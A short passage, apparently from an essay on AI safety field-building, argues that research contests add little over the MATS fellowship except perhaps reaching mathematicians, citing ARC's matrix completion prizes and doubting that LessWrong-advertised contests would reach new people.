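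MATS also concluded that changing its selection process wouldn't improve its cohorts dramatically, because their quality depended more on who applied. The best remaining argument for contests is that they could attract people who would never fill in a fellowship application, such as mathematicians who care about a precise problem but haven't thought about AI safety. ARC tried to offer this kind of problem with its matrix completion prizes. But a contest advertised mainly on LessWrong would reach many people who already know about MATS and could apply there.
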